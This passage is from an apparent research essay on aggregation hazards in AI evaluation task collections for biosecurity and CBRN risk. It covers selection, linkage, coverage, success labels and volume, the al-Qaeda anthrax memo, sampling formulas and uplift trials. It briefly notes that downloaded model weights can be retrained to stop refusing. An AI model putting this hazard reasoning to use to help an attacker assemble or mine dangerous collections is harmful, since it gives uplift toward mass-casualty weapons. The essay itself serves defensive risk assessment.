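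A footnote in the 1991 paper shows how every item could pass the test individually while the whole set fails it. The risks of releasing many items may be independent, so that they add up in full, while some of the benefits may be the same benefit repeated, which should count only once.

Suppose that publishing any one of the 4,000 tasks does 0.01 units of harm and 0.02 units of good. Judged on its own, each task looks worth publishing. The harms of publishing all of them add up to 40, but the benefits add up to less than 80, because outsiders who want to check the team's methods learn most of what they need from the first few hundred tasks. If the total benefit is 10, publishing everything does a net 30 units of harm.

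This example involves no aggregation hazard, since the collection's harm equals the sum of its items' harms. Quist treats the point as a minor qualification and notes that the other arguments against classifying compilations do not depend on it. For evaluators, harm that simply adds up might be the more common problem. It can occur without any hidden pattern among the tasks if a team approves them one at a time and never checks how much harm the last thousand add.

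### How many items are too many

If a few items are harmless and all of them together are not, there should be some number at which the collection becomes harmful. Quist cites a puzzle about this from a 1982 article by E. Smith, in which the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 together are secret. The puzzle is whether a list of 23 silos should be secret, or a list of 498 or 499.

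Quist added a real example in the 1993 version of *Classification of Compilations of Information*. Under some communications security guides, individual inventory reports were unclassified but a "substantially complete" list for a facility was classified. Quist asks whether that means 75% of the inventory, or 85%, 95% or 99%. The guides were for people who applied existing classification decisions, but because the phrase was vague, they had to make a new decision each time.

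An attacker who knows one location can threaten one silo, while an attacker who knows all 500 can plan to destroy the whole force. The harm can grow steadily between the two without a natural place to draw a line, so the puzzle doesn't prove that 500 locations are as harmless as one. Similarly, most people accept that a speed limit of 30 is somewhat arbitrary without concluding that any speed is safe.

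A more serious difficulty is that a collection can be split up. Quist considered a rule under which 100 different items at one level of secrecy would count as a single item at the next level up. Under that rule, one report with 60 items and another with 50 would each stay below the limit, but anyone who read both would have seen more than 100. Quist thought the rule sound in theory but recommended against adopting it because such cases would come up constantly. The lower court in the Army case made a similar point, noting that different people could request the units' ratings one at a time. A general replied that the Army would have noticed early.

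An evaluation team might release a whole collection in parts without noticing. If it divides 4,000 tasks equally among four partners, someone could reassemble the collection if all four shares leaked or the partners agreed to pool them. A limit on the size of each release does not help unless the team also tracks the total released.

Counting items is an even less reliable way to judge hazard for tasks than for silos. One silo's location is roughly as informative as another's, but 23 tasks could be 23 versions of the same question or could cover every step toward a goal. Suppose the 4,000 tasks were spread evenly over the twenty steps toward some goal. A random sample of 40 tasks, or 1% of the collection, would on average include tasks from about 17 of the steps. A team that published this as a small illustrative sample would therefore reveal most of the steps the collection covers.

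Coverage measures only whether a step appears, and a single question may reveal very little about its step. But the example shows that a percentage is the wrong kind of limit. It would make more sense to limit which steps appear, how much detail they include and how they are linked. The Third Circuit declined to say how many entries would make the picture guessable, because it thought the Defense Department was better placed to judge. An AI developer's reviewer has to make that judgement personally, probably with less information.

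### Whether a model's selection counts as expertise

How Quist's exception applies to machine-written tasks depends on what the model contributes. If a model that selects, filters and groups tasks is doing clerical work, its output is like the table of road distances, and Quist would see no reason to restrict it. If the model contributes what an expert would, the output is more like a handbook or a review article.

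Much of the process that Lu and colleagues describe looks clerical. Comparing texts for similarity and grouping the close ones requires no understanding of what is dangerous. The person who starts the program doesn't need to know the subject either. This is close to Quist's test, which says a compilation has no added substance if somebody without expertise could prepare it. Different runs of the program also covered similar ground, as one would expect from a mechanical procedure applied to widely available knowledge.

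Other parts look more like judgement. The model selects topics for questions and discards proposals that another model does not rate as interestingly new. It estimates how hard each task is and can explain why the ability is worth testing. In a dangerous domain, the instructions would probably include a threat model, so the program would also select which steps of an attack to write questions about. Ackerman and colleagues needed ten biosecurity experts to do that work by hand and produce a list of 117 attacker tasks. If a model produced a list of similar quality, it would be odd to call the work clerical because a computer did it.

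The two answers conflict because Quist's test combines the question of whether making the compilation required an expert with the question of whether the compilation contains information that its items lack. These questions had the same answer when people did all the compiling, because a selection that reflected expertise came from an expert. A capable model lets someone with no knowledge of the subject obtain a selection that an expert might have made, so the maker's ignorance no longer shows that the compilation is clerical.

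A collection's danger depends more on its content than on whether the person who ordered it understood the choices behind it. An attacker who reads a well-chosen list benefits from those choices either way. The test in *Executive Order 13526* also concerns the result, specifically whether the compiled information reveals a new association. The trade secret law that Quist cites is similar, and can protect a combination of publicly known components if the combination is unique and gives its owner a competitive advantage. The ease of making a selection is also relevant, because it affects whether the attacker could have obtained the same thing elsewhere.

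Whether a model's selection is good is an empirical question. A model can choose questions that sound important to a layperson and miss those a specialist would ask, and such a selection might mislead an attacker. *FUSE* found that its model judge differed from human experts by roughly 20 points out of 100 on average, which suggests some caution in trusting a model's opinion about what matters in these domains. Newer models will probably do better, which will make the comparison with a clerk less convincing.

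A reviewer can judge each part of the collection separately. Generating a shuffled pile of questions with a model told only to vary the topic is close to clerical work. Choosing questions to fit a threat model adds judgement of uncertain quality. The measured results of tested models and an expert's verdict on each task are new facts, which nobody could have copied from a textbook. In the opening case, the reviewer read all 4,000 tasks and approved them as sound tests. Looking for dangerous items made the collection safer, but the approvals also added some of the substance that Quist's exception is about.

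### Whether an attacker could make the same list

The strongest objection to restricting a raw collection is that making one is now so easy. An adversary can generate the items with a program instead of gathering them from many sources, as Quist's adversary had to. At the prices reported by Lu and colleagues, 4,000 tasks would cost about as much as a laptop.

Quist considered the opposite case, in which compiling the items takes an adversary a lot of work. Secrecy might then be worthwhile just to make the adversary do that work. Governments already used this reasoning for scientific measurements that a rival could make with known methods but only at great expense. A "substantial effort" exception would have extended it to compilations. Quist rejected the exception, arguing that the measurements needed scientific skill while a clerical compilation needed only time. Most American courts similarly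 held that hard work alone did not earn a compilation copyright protection.

A figure for what counts as substantial effort dates from 1945, when the leaders of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, decided what to include in the Smyth Report, their public account of the work. They allowed the release of information that a group of 15 competent scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover in a well-equipped college laboratory within a year. Quist knew of no other case in which officials had put a figure on the effort, and thought that 15 person-years was still an appropriate measure for the Department of Energy nearly half a century later.

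A machine-written collection falls far short of the 15 person-year threshold. At 2,000 hours a year, 15 person-years is 30,000 hours, or seven and a half hours for each of the 4,000 tasks. Generating the tasks takes almost no human time. Even if an expert spent 15 minutes checking each one, the checking would take 1,000 hours, or half a person-year. On this measure, a government that had accepted the exception would still have released both the raw list and the checked one.

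The guideline, however, assumed that the adversary was a group of competent scientists with a laboratory, and the main concern was other governments. *Information-Disclosure Risks and Benefits* warns that adversaries may be at very different stages of development. The United States kept some nuclear production technology secret long after the Soviet Union had mastered it, because the information would still have helped less advanced countries. A collection could likewise help a small group without trained members even if it were useless to a state laboratory. Such a group may be unable to do half a year's worth of expert checking, however long it spends.

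Person-years have also become a less reliable measure of effort. Work that once took 15 scientists a year may take far fewer people with a capable model, and the labor required will keep falling. A team that protects a collection because it would be laborious to reproduce has to re-estimate that labor whenever a much better model becomes available for download.

Downloadable models are also the main reason to take the objection seriously in late 2026. The Singapore Consensus estimates that they trail the best closed models by at most a year. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can retrain it to stop refusing, so an attacker doesn't need access to a developer's unrestricted version. With such a model and some modest programming, the attacker could produce a raw list much like the team's, or skip the list and ask the model directly.

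For an attacker like this, a raw collection adds little or nothing to the baseline, even if the tasks interact strongly, because the attacker can get the same interactions from a home-made list. The objection shows that a positive interaction may not be worth protecting, but not that the sum of zeros was right.

A home-made list lacks reliable checking. Ackerman and colleagues discarded more than half of their queries and most of their candidate prompts, often because the items were repetitive, unclear or too easy to look up. An attacker with 4,000 unchecked tasks has a similar mixture and may be unable to tell the good ones from the rest.

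Knowing what has survived testing can be valuable. Quist cites an estimate that the United States spent about $10 million developing one kind of military hardware, and that a rival who knew which technical approach had worked could do it for about $2 million. An approved test question is much less informative than a working design, because it shows only that an expert thought the question was sound and relevant. But it still narrows an attacker's search, and if the team also stores checked answers, an attacker could use them to find errors in a downloaded model's answers.

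Models can also do part of the checking, so this advantage will probably shrink. For now, the objection is fairly convincing for raw tasks and a skilled attacker, but weaker for checked tasks with measured results, especially if the attacker has no expert to consult.

There is also less reason to share the raw tasks when they are easy to generate. Other evaluators can run the same program, so they lose little if the team keeps its output private. They would benefit more from the experts' corrections and the measured difficulty of each task, which are also the parts an attacker would find hardest to reproduce.

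## What a collection can tell an attacker that its items do not

An attacker with a downloaded model could write thousands of raw tasks, so the 4,000 tasks in the opening case are not dangerous just because there are a lot of them. A reviewer needs a more specific reason for concern. Convergence Analysis, a research group, makes a similar point in a summary of Bostrom's paper, where it suggests the term "potential information hazard" for cases in which people have no particular reason to expect harm and only want to keep the possibility in mind. In a task collection, the specific reasons to look for are selection, linkage, coverage, success labels and volume.

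### What can belong to a set

Bostrom distinguishes six ways information can create risk. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as a blueprint. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all a well-prepared developer needs, even without the details. An attention hazard comes from pointing to something already public. A template hazard arises when people can copy an implicit pattern, such as a way of organizing work. A signaling hazard comes from what a message reveals about its sender, and an evocation hazard comes from vivid presentation.

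Data and ideas are usually in single items, where a reviewer checking one item at a time can find them. But a set can also convey an idea that no single item contains, as the two notes about Maya's party did.

A collection can create attention and template hazards even when no single item does. The frequency of a topic can draw an attacker's attention to it, and the way an evaluator has divided up an attacker's work can serve as a template. The number of tasks per domain can also be a signal, since a developer that writes 4,000 tasks about one domain and 50 about another reveals which one worries it more. Vivid wording, by contrast, is visible in individual items.

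A bakery's exam can serve as an analogy for a dangerous collection. The bakery writes 300 questions about ordinary baking to test its apprentices. The harm in this analogy is a rival copying the bakery's best-selling cake.

### Selection

Suppose the cake contains one unusual ingredient, and the rival has a wholesaler's catalogue with 200 candidates. Trying them in random order would take an average of 100.5 test cakes. The exam mentions five of the candidates, so the rival tries those first. If the right one is certain to be among the five, the rival needs an average of three test cakes. If there is a 50% chance that it is, the average is 53. If the bakery picked the five at random, the average is still 100.5.

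The rival therefore benefits from the judgement behind the list, which Quist counted as added substance. Bostrom points out that the better defenders focus on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions may be to an adversary. A good evaluation team's list may therefore help an adversary more than a careless team's would.

Some large collections reveal very little through their proportions. *AILuminate* (2025), a general safety benchmark from the consortium MLCommons, has 24,000 prompts split equally among hazard categories, so nobody can tell from the counts which category its makers thought most dangerous. An evaluation team could set equal quotas too, but its choice of questions within each category would still reflect some judgement. Quotas would also make the test less informative if some steps are harder than others and deserve more questions.

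### Linkage

The exam might reveal that the syrup has to cool before the baker adds it, or it might group the questions by the time of day the work happens. Ten steps can go in 3,628,800 orders. If the exam groups them into three for the morning, four for midday and three for the evening, only 864 orders remain. An experienced baker would immediately rule out most of the original orders anyway, so the grouping saves them much less work than it saves a novice.

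Some evaluators want such links. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), a biosecurity benchmark from SecureBio, recommends that tasks correspond to steps on a pathway to harm, so that evaluators can use the scores to estimate a model's chance of completing the whole pathway. It also recommends minimizing information hazards, which is harder when the tasks follow the pathway closely. The five-level biothreat hierarchy also has built-in links, and *BioVeil MATRIX* notes that the hierarchy accounts for attackers' capability levels and operational requirements.

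Deleting the headings may not hide the purpose of a task. Liu and colleagues worded one prompt to conceal its harmful purpose, but several models detected that purpose and refused to answer. An attacker could likewise give a shuffled collection to a capable model and ask what the tasks have in common.

### Coverage and visible gaps

A collection that mentions every step of an attack can work as a checklist. An attacker may know how to do most of the steps and fail because they overlooked one. Reading the collection would reveal the missing step, even if the task that covers it contained no instructions.

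*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) compares hazardous information to a piece of a puzzle. A piece is less hazardous when many other pieces are still unknown, and the pieces hardest to discover are the most hazardous. The first half of a checklist may therefore be of little use to someone who can't find the rest, while the last few entries could be very useful. This is one way a collection can be more hazardous than the sum of its items. But a collection with 90% of the steps may still lack the only one that is hard to find.

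Gaps can be informative too. If the exam has a heading for every stage of the work but the page under "glaze" is blank, the rival will suspect that the glaze is the secret. Ackerman and colleagues faced a version of this problem when they withheld the details of four of nine categories. A gap is less revealing when readers can't tell whether the writers hid something, forgot it or ran out of time.

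The most revealing gaps in a collection are the tasks a team removes after sharing it. Anyone with both versions can compare them to get a short list of what the team considered too dangerous. Lewis and colleagues warn about imposing secrecy late for a similar reason, because a public argument over whether information should have come out also shows bad actors which approaches experts fear.

### Success labels

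If a collection includes AI models' scores on its tasks, an attacker can learn which model is good at a particular task and therefore which one to ask. This helps even an attacker who lacks the expertise to compare the models' answers.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which tests how easily people can get around models' safeguards, suggests asking whether releasing such results merely documents a weakness or materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it. Reporting that some models answer some dangerous questions only documents a weakness, but a table with 4,000 rows and a column for each model could save an attacker real work.

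Bakerlee and Alexanian (2024) make the same distinction in *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, a guide for people new to the field. They consider it safe to mention that some companies don't screen their customers' orders adequately, but they regard a list of those companies as a hazard.

Labels also stay accurate longer for some kinds of model than for others. A developer can improve the safeguards on a model it runs, which makes an old score misleading. Nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded, so a record of what it can do remains accurate as long as anyone has a copy. Refusal rates deserve the same care as scores. Liu and colleagues published both for the models they tested, but their benchmark has only three tasks, so the results are much less detailed than those from a large collection would be.

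A success can be informative regardless of which model achieved it. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) warns that results could demonstrate new offensive technologies and so encourage others to invest in them. The paper repeats a remark about the first nuclear weapons, that no secret about their design was worth as much as the knowledge that someone could build one.

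### Volume

The rival's apprentice would learn very little from one answered exam question, but could learn much of the bakery's way of working from 300. Shevlane and colleagues apply this reasoning to evaluation datasets, which they call dual-use because other people could fine-tune models on them. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. They mention the risk in one sentence and do not measure it, so its size is uncertain.

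The risk depends on what the collection contains besides questions. Reference answers turn the tasks into worked examples. Scoring code can be useful even without answers, because an attacker can train a model by having it attempt each task many times and rewarding the attempts that score well. Questions alone are the least useful. An attacker could have a stronger model answer them, but then most of the knowledge would come from that model.

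A few thousand examples are a tiny amount compared with a large model's original training data, so they may do more to bring out knowledge the model already has than to add any.

The most direct way to measure the effect would be to fine-tune a model on the collection and test it, but this could produce a more dangerous model. Shevlane and colleagues compare original research that gives a model dangerous abilities to "gain-of-function" research, in which virologists give a virus new properties to study it. A team could get a rough estimate more safely by using a harmless collection of the same size and format.

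### Checking for each mechanism

The reviewer can look for each mechanism in particular parts of the collection. The evidence in the last column would make a mechanism unlikely but would not rule it out.

| Mechanism | Where to look | Evidence that it is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Choice of questions, number per topic, recorded reasons for including them | Topics and proportions match those of a standard textbook |
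| Linkage | Headings, identifiers, hierarchies, shared scenarios, references between tasks | A specialist with the shuffled tasks reconstructs the order no better than one with only public sources |
| Coverage | The questions, together with any outline or list of categories | Several hard steps are missing, and no heading or blank shows where they belong |
| Success labels | Scores and refusals for each task, difficulty estimates, rated replies | The only results are averages over many varied tasks |
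| Volume | Reference answers, scoring code, highly rated replies | There are no answers or scoring code, or downloadable models already do as well on the tasks as the reference answers |

The person who approved the tasks should not also do the linkage test, because they have seen the headings and can't forget them. A specialist who has seen only the shuffled tasks is in a position more like an attacker's.

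### The al-Qaeda memo

The best-known evidence that warnings can attract an attacker is a 15 April 1999 message from Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's second-in-command, to its military commander, Muhammad Atef. *Wall Street Journal* reporter Alan Cullison found it in files on computers bought in Kabul in late 2001. Fox News' *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files* reports that the newspaper paid a looter $1,100 for a desktop computer and that US officials confirmed its files were authentic.

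*Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, by René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna, published by the Combating Terrorism Center, reproduces a long passage from Cullison's later article. In it, al-Zawahiri calls the weapons extremely dangerous but admits that the group became aware of them only after "the enemy drew our attention" to them, by warning again and again how simply people could make them from materials that are easy to get. The website 911plus quotes the message from a book by Peter Bergen, with the same wording but a bracketed note that the weapons were "chemical and biological".

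Retellings can overstate the message. Bakerlee and Alexanian write that al-Qaeda became aware of biological weapons and "began pursuing" them only after the warnings. The sentence in the message mentions only awareness, and it covers chemical weapons too. The inference about pursuit is reasonable, since Pita and Gunaratna date the start of the programme to May 1999, a month after the message. But al-Zawahiri also refers to an earlier discussion with Atef, so their interest began before the message.

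George Tenet, a former CIA director, instead attributed that interest to the 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Pita and Gunaratna suggest that al-Zawahiri may have meant a November 1997 television appearance in which US Defense Secretary William Cohen held up a bag of sugar to show how little of a biological weapon could kill half of Washington. They also report that al-Qaeda's formal structure in the early 1990s included a committee on weapons of mass destruction. If so, the group knew about such weapons well before Cohen's broadcast, regardless of what al-Zawahiri remembered in 1999.

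The memo is still evidence that an adversary noticed public warnings and believed they had mattered. The warnings were about ease as well as danger, so they resemble a difficulty label in a task collection. But one case can't show how often warnings have this effect, because groups that heard the same warnings and ignored them left no such memo. It also can't show that a technical dataset would attract as much attention as a cabinet member holding up a prop on national television.

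Another part of the message may be more relevant to collections. The remark about the enemy appears in a list of points that al-Zawahiri had taken from a book about the weapons. The book also led him to other books and journal articles, which he listed for Atef to obtain. Here a compilation helped a hostile reader find public sources. Even so, al-Zawahiri thought finding a specialist was the fastest, safest and cheapest course.

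The programme began with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Its first scientist failed to obtain the material it needed, and al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. A second recruit was still working when the US-led invasion forced the group to abandon its laboratory. A US commission later concluded that the programme had been more advanced than intelligence agencies first thought. Al-Qaeda never carried out an attack with what it was trying to make.

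Lewis and colleagues give an older example of unwanted attention. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of biological weapons, and they write that this public rejection inspired Japan's own programme by showing that Western powers considered the weapons useful. Together, the two cases make the mechanism credible, but neither is enough to estimate its strength.

### The dispute over open discussion

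Biosecurity writers disagree about how much to discuss in public, and the more cautious ones argue that a general idea can be most of the danger. If the hard part is realizing that something is possible, someone who has realized it may find the remaining steps comparatively easy. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, describes how publishing a laboratory method led to media coverage that spelled out its implications, which spread the hazard much further than the technical paper could have.

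Cautious writers also doubt that someone else would soon have had the same idea. Bakerlee and Alexanian note that Darwin worked out natural selection about 20 years before Wallace did, and they suggest that the bicycle could also have been invented earlier than it was. In their example, one weapon design accounts for 5% of the risk of a biological catastrophe over the next 30 years. Someone will discover it in ten years anyway, which leaves 20 years of exposure. Publishing it today would extend the exposure to 30 years and increase the risk from the design by half.

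The conclusion that this could add 2.5 percentage points to the total risk is correct only if the design itself has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the design accounts for 5% of a total risk of, say, 10%, the increase is 0.25 percentage points. The increase also depends heavily on how long it would otherwise take for the information to become available. If anyone could generate a collection with a downloaded model a year from now, publishing it today would raise the exposure by about 3%, from 29 years to 30.

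One argument for openness is that secrecy may hurt defenders more than attackers, because defenders need to know about many threats and an attacker needs only one. *Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack*, an essay addressed to the effective altruism movement, argues that without open discourse and feedback the biosecurity field may struggle to understand either the risks or how well its countermeasures work. It proposes a moderated forum with controlled access, which stops far short of full publication.

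Lewis and colleagues describe a case in which secrecy hindered research. Researchers reported a new toxin, claimed that existing treatments did not neutralize it, and withheld its genetic sequence. This limited the number of groups that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories received samples, their results contradicted the claim. Earlier sharing might have exposed the mistake sooner.

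Other sceptics argue that attackers rarely lack ideas but fail to carry them out. Bain and Cirincione (2006), in *Exaggerating the Threat of Bioterrorism*, endorse the biological weapons expert Milton Leitenberg's view that officials credited terrorists with scientific abilities that only states had. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation similarly points to repeated difficulties in making and spreading such weapons in state programmes and failed terrorist attempts. Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks failed even though the group had money and equipment.

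This history is reassuring about collections of general ideas, but less so about the collections evaluators want to build, because evaluators put extra effort into the practical steps where attackers fail. A set of troubleshooting tasks targets the obstacle that the sceptics rely on. The evidence also dates from before AI models could give much practical help. In Liu and colleagues' tests, every model scored above the median human expert on all three tasks, though succeeding at three tasks is far from completing an attack.

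The two sides may also have different attackers in mind. Lewis and colleagues argue that people can share easily discovered hazards widely if the only likely attackers are a few sophisticated ones, who probably know of these hazards already. If there are many unsophisticated attackers, most of them might not reach even an obvious insight alone.

Bakerlee and Alexanian concede that caution limits coordination and makes it harder for newcomers to learn. They accept careful disclosure to a few people who can develop defences. They also thought that the published tests of AI models they knew of in early 2024 were fairly responsible, partly because these tests focused on known routes to harm and did not search for new ones. A program that rewards novelty, like Lu and colleagues', could begin searching for new routes unless its instructions restrict it to known ones.

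### Features that reduce the hazard

Irrelevant tasks make the important ones harder to find, but only if the attacker can't filter them out. Topic labels make filtering easy, as the 304 specific questions in the *FUSE* module showed, and a capable model could do much of this filtering without labels. Irrelevant tasks therefore protect best against an attacker who doesn't know what to ask the model to look for.

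Errors can do more damage to a procedure than to a test. If a 20-step procedure combines 20 answers, each with an independent 95% chance of being correct, the chance that all of them are correct is about 36%. At 80% per answer, it falls to about 1%. Pita and Gunaratna observed that the manuals jihadists shared online contained useless procedures for some materials, and a raw machine-written collection may have similar faults. But an attacker with a specialist or a good model can correct some of the errors, and evaluators can't rely on a test with wrong answers. Planting errors would ruin the collection for legitimate users and could cause accidents if somebody followed the faulty instructions.

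Duplicates add little to what a collection covers. They can still draw attention to a step if readers take the repetition as a sign of importance, and varied wordings of the same answered question may be useful for training a model. Removing duplicates makes the collection a better test, but it also makes it quicker for an attacker to read.

Tasks that state a goal without a method reveal the least. For example, "Make a cake that stays moist for a week" is a demanding test for a baker's apprentice, but a rival bakery that read it would learn only that the apprentice's bakery cares about moist cakes. A team could write many of its dangerous tasks this way and leave the method to the tested model.

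A team that strips the means from its questions may still leave them in the scoring rubric, because somebody has to decide what a good answer contains. *BioDisclose* has 24 scenarios, each with a restricted objective and five "critical-detail slots" (120 in all), which identify the information that would make an answer more specific or more useful as a procedure. The slots help evaluators measure how far a reply goes beyond generalities, but a filled-in set would also give an attacker a list of what to find out. Teams should therefore check the rubric as well as the questions.

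## Estimating how much a collection would help an attacker

A reviewer who finds success labels or an ordered outline in a collection has a reason to worry, but still needs some idea of how large the danger is. In principle, the expected harm from a leak is

$$H(C) = N\,(s_1 - s_0)\,D,$$

where $N$ is the number of attackers who obtain the collection, $s_0$ is the chance that one of them succeeds without it, $s_1$ is the chance with it, and $D$ is the damage that a success would do. Nobody knows these values for a real attack. A team can still estimate how much searching the collection saves and how many steps a partial release reveals, and it can measure the difference between $s_1$ and $s_0$ on a harmless goal. Every number in the calculations below is illustrative, while the trial results later in the section are real.

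### The cost of searching

An attacker without guidance has to check leads, meaning topics or approaches that might be worth pursuing, until one proves useful. If a share $p$ of the leads is useful and the attacker picks them at random from a very large pool, the expected number of checks up to the first useful lead is

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} n\,(1-p)^{n-1}p = \frac{1}{p}.$$

If a share $q$ of the leads in the collection is useful, an attacker who has the collection needs $1/q$ checks on average.

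Suppose that one in 500 public leads is useful, compared with one in 50 leads in the collection. The expected number of checks needed to find a useful one falls from 500 to 50. If each check takes two hours, the attacker saves 900 hours, or nearly half a working year.

The saving depends on good selection, as with the bakery's exam. If nobody has checked the collection for usefulness and its topics are no better than random ones, $q$ is also 1/500 and the attacker still needs 500 checks, whether the collection has 4,000 tasks or 40,000. Unchecked machine-written tasks are probably somewhat better than random.

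The public literature may also be the wrong comparison, because an attacker can generate a list of leads with a downloaded model. If one in 60 of those leads were useful, the attacker would need 60 checks without the collection. The collection would then save 10 checks instead of 450.

A team could estimate $q$ by having an expert rate a random sample of leads from the collection. It could estimate $p$ the same way from a comparison list, and it should mix the two samples so that the expert can't tell where a lead came from. Useful leads are rare, which makes $p$ hard to estimate. If the expert rated 300 public leads and found none useful, the true share could still be as high as 1%, because at that rate a sample of 300 would contain no useful leads about 5% of the time. The expected number of checks needed to find a useful lead might be 100 or 5,000. Anyone who saw the ratings could also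 use them to find the best leads in the collection, so the team should keep the totals and delete the individual ratings.

### Publishing a random sample

A team might hope to limit the danger by publishing only a small part of its collection. Suppose the goal takes $k$ steps and the collection has $r$ interchangeable tasks for each, any one of which would reveal that the step exists. The team publishes a random fraction $f$ of the tasks. A step stays hidden only if none of its $r$ tasks appears, which has a probability of $(1-f)^r$. The probability that every step appears is therefore

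$$\left(1-(1-f)^r\right)^k.$$

For a goal with eight steps and a team that publishes a tenth of its tasks ($k = 8$, $f = 0.1$), the results depend heavily on $r$:

| Tasks per step | Average number of steps that appear | Chance that all eight appear |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | $10^{-8}$ |
| 5 | 3.3 | 0.0008 |
| 10 | 5.2 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 7.0 | 0.35 |
| 50 | almost 8 | 0.96 |

With one task per step, the team has a one in 100 million chance of revealing the whole route. With 20 tasks per step, the chance is about 35%, and a sample reveals seven of the eight steps on average. A small random sample therefore protects very little when a collection has many tasks for each step.

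A large machine-written collection could easily be that redundant. If the 4,000 tasks in the opening case were spread evenly over eight steps, each step would have 500, and publishing 1% of the tasks would reveal every step about 95% of the time. With twenty steps, as in the earlier example, it would do so only about 6% of the time.

Removing near-duplicates before sampling makes the sample much less likely to reveal all eight steps. If it reduces the number of tasks per step from 20 to 5, the chance falls from 35% to less than 0.1%.

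The formula assumes that each task has the same chance of being in the sample, independently of the others, and that every step has the same number of tasks. Real collections have more tasks for some steps than for others. If seven steps have 20 tasks each and the eighth has only one, the chance of revealing all eight falls to 4%. But evaluators who put extra effort into the hard steps will write more tasks for them, which makes those steps more likely to appear in the sample than the easy ones.

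Separate releases also add up. If three partners each receive their own random tenth of the collection and pool what they have, they hold about 27% of the tasks. With 20 tasks per step, they would have about a 99% chance of seeing every step.

A team can reveal less by choosing which steps to publish. It could release every task for one step, an eighth of the collection, and reveal nothing about the other seven steps as long as the released tasks don't mention them.

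An attacker who knows the steps may also be unable to carry them out. If an attacker who knows all eight steps has an independent 50% chance of carrying out each one, the chance of completing them all is about 0.4%. At 90% per step it is 43%, so the estimate depends heavily on how hard the steps are. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warn against relying on attackers' inexperience in the laboratory, because the simplest route to biological misuse requires only foundational skills. If they are right, a list of steps for that route is more dangerous than one would conclude from the 0.4% figure.

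### An experiment with three groups

These calculations rest on guesses about how people would use a collection. An experiment could replace some of the guesses with measurements. It should use a harmless proxy goal, because a successful trial with a dangerous goal would produce good attack plans.

Suppose the goal is to write a plan for restoring a mechanical clock that hasn't run for fifty years. The knowledge is public but scattered, the order of the steps matters, and most people have never tried it. The researchers use the program that wrote the dangerous collection to write tasks about clocks, with about as many tasks per step. They then assign novices at random to three groups:

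- The first group receives no tasks.
- The second receives all the tasks in shuffled order, without headings.
- The third receives the same tasks organized by step, in the right order.

Everyone also has internet access and the same downloaded model, so the comparison starts from a realistic baseline. Clockmakers then judge whether each plan would work, without knowing which group wrote it.

Only the gap between the last two groups measures aggregation, because those groups have the same tasks. The gap between the first two also includes whatever people learn from individual tasks. The measure probably underestimates the effect of aggregation, since even a shuffled set draws attention to certain topics. A fourth group could receive the same number of tasks drawn at random from a clockmaking textbook, which would show how much the choice of topics helps.

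The study would need a lot of people. If the researchers expect success rates of $p_1$ and $p_2$ in the two groups, with an average of $\bar p$, a standard formula for the size of each group is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}.$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. To detect a difference between success rates of 30% and 45%, the researchers need about 163 people per group, or 489 in total. To detect a difference between 30% and 35%, they would need nearly 1,400 per group.

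The test is two-sided because the tasks might hinder people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a 2026 methods paper, avoids "uplift" as its main label partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

The researchers should also choose a goal of moderate difficulty. If only 5% of the shuffled group succeeded, the researchers would need more than 430 people per group to detect a doubling to 10%. Scoring the plans on a scale would usually require fewer people than grading them pass or fail.

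Reading time is another practical problem, since 4,000 tasks at one minute each would take 67 hours. The researchers could cut the set to a few hundred, or they could let participants give the whole set to the model, as a real attacker probably would. The model might then sort the shuffled tasks, which would shrink the gap between the last two groups. That result would mean that deleting the headings from a collection achieves little.

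Applying the result to a dangerous collection requires assuming that organizing the tasks would multiply the odds of success by the same factor. A rise from 30% to 45% multiplies the odds by about 1.9. If an attacker with the shuffled tasks had a 0.1% chance of success, organizing them would raise the chance to about 0.19%. With five such attackers per leak, about one leak in 220 would lead to a successful attack that would otherwise have failed. However, a factor measured on clocks may not apply to weapons. Repeating the study with several unrelated goals would at least show whether the factor varies between harmless subjects.

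### What trials with human participants have found

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) is the uplift study that comes closest so far to the worry about collections. It examines whether a model helps people with little training turn dispersed information into a coherent plan. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

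The researchers recruited 527 people with limited technical education, each of whom planned a hypothetical attack in one of the four domains. A control group had one day and only the internet. Another group had the model from the start. A third planned without the model on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. Each group had between 35 and 49 people in each domain. Sixty-seven experts scored the plans without knowing which came from people with the model.

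This design separates help with writing a plan from scratch ("generative" uplift) from help with improving an existing one ("revisionist" uplift). The researchers, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, called uplift material only if both comparisons were statistically significant and both differences were at least 10% of the scale. Only the radiological domain met that standard. After Amazon added safety training and updated its content moderation, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

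However, the experts rated between 19% and 69% of the model's instruction, depending on the domain, as equal to an expert teacher's. Expert-level instruction was therefore much more common than material uplift. A reviewer should expect the same pattern in a collection, and should not infer from well-written, accurate tasks that people would achieve much more with them.

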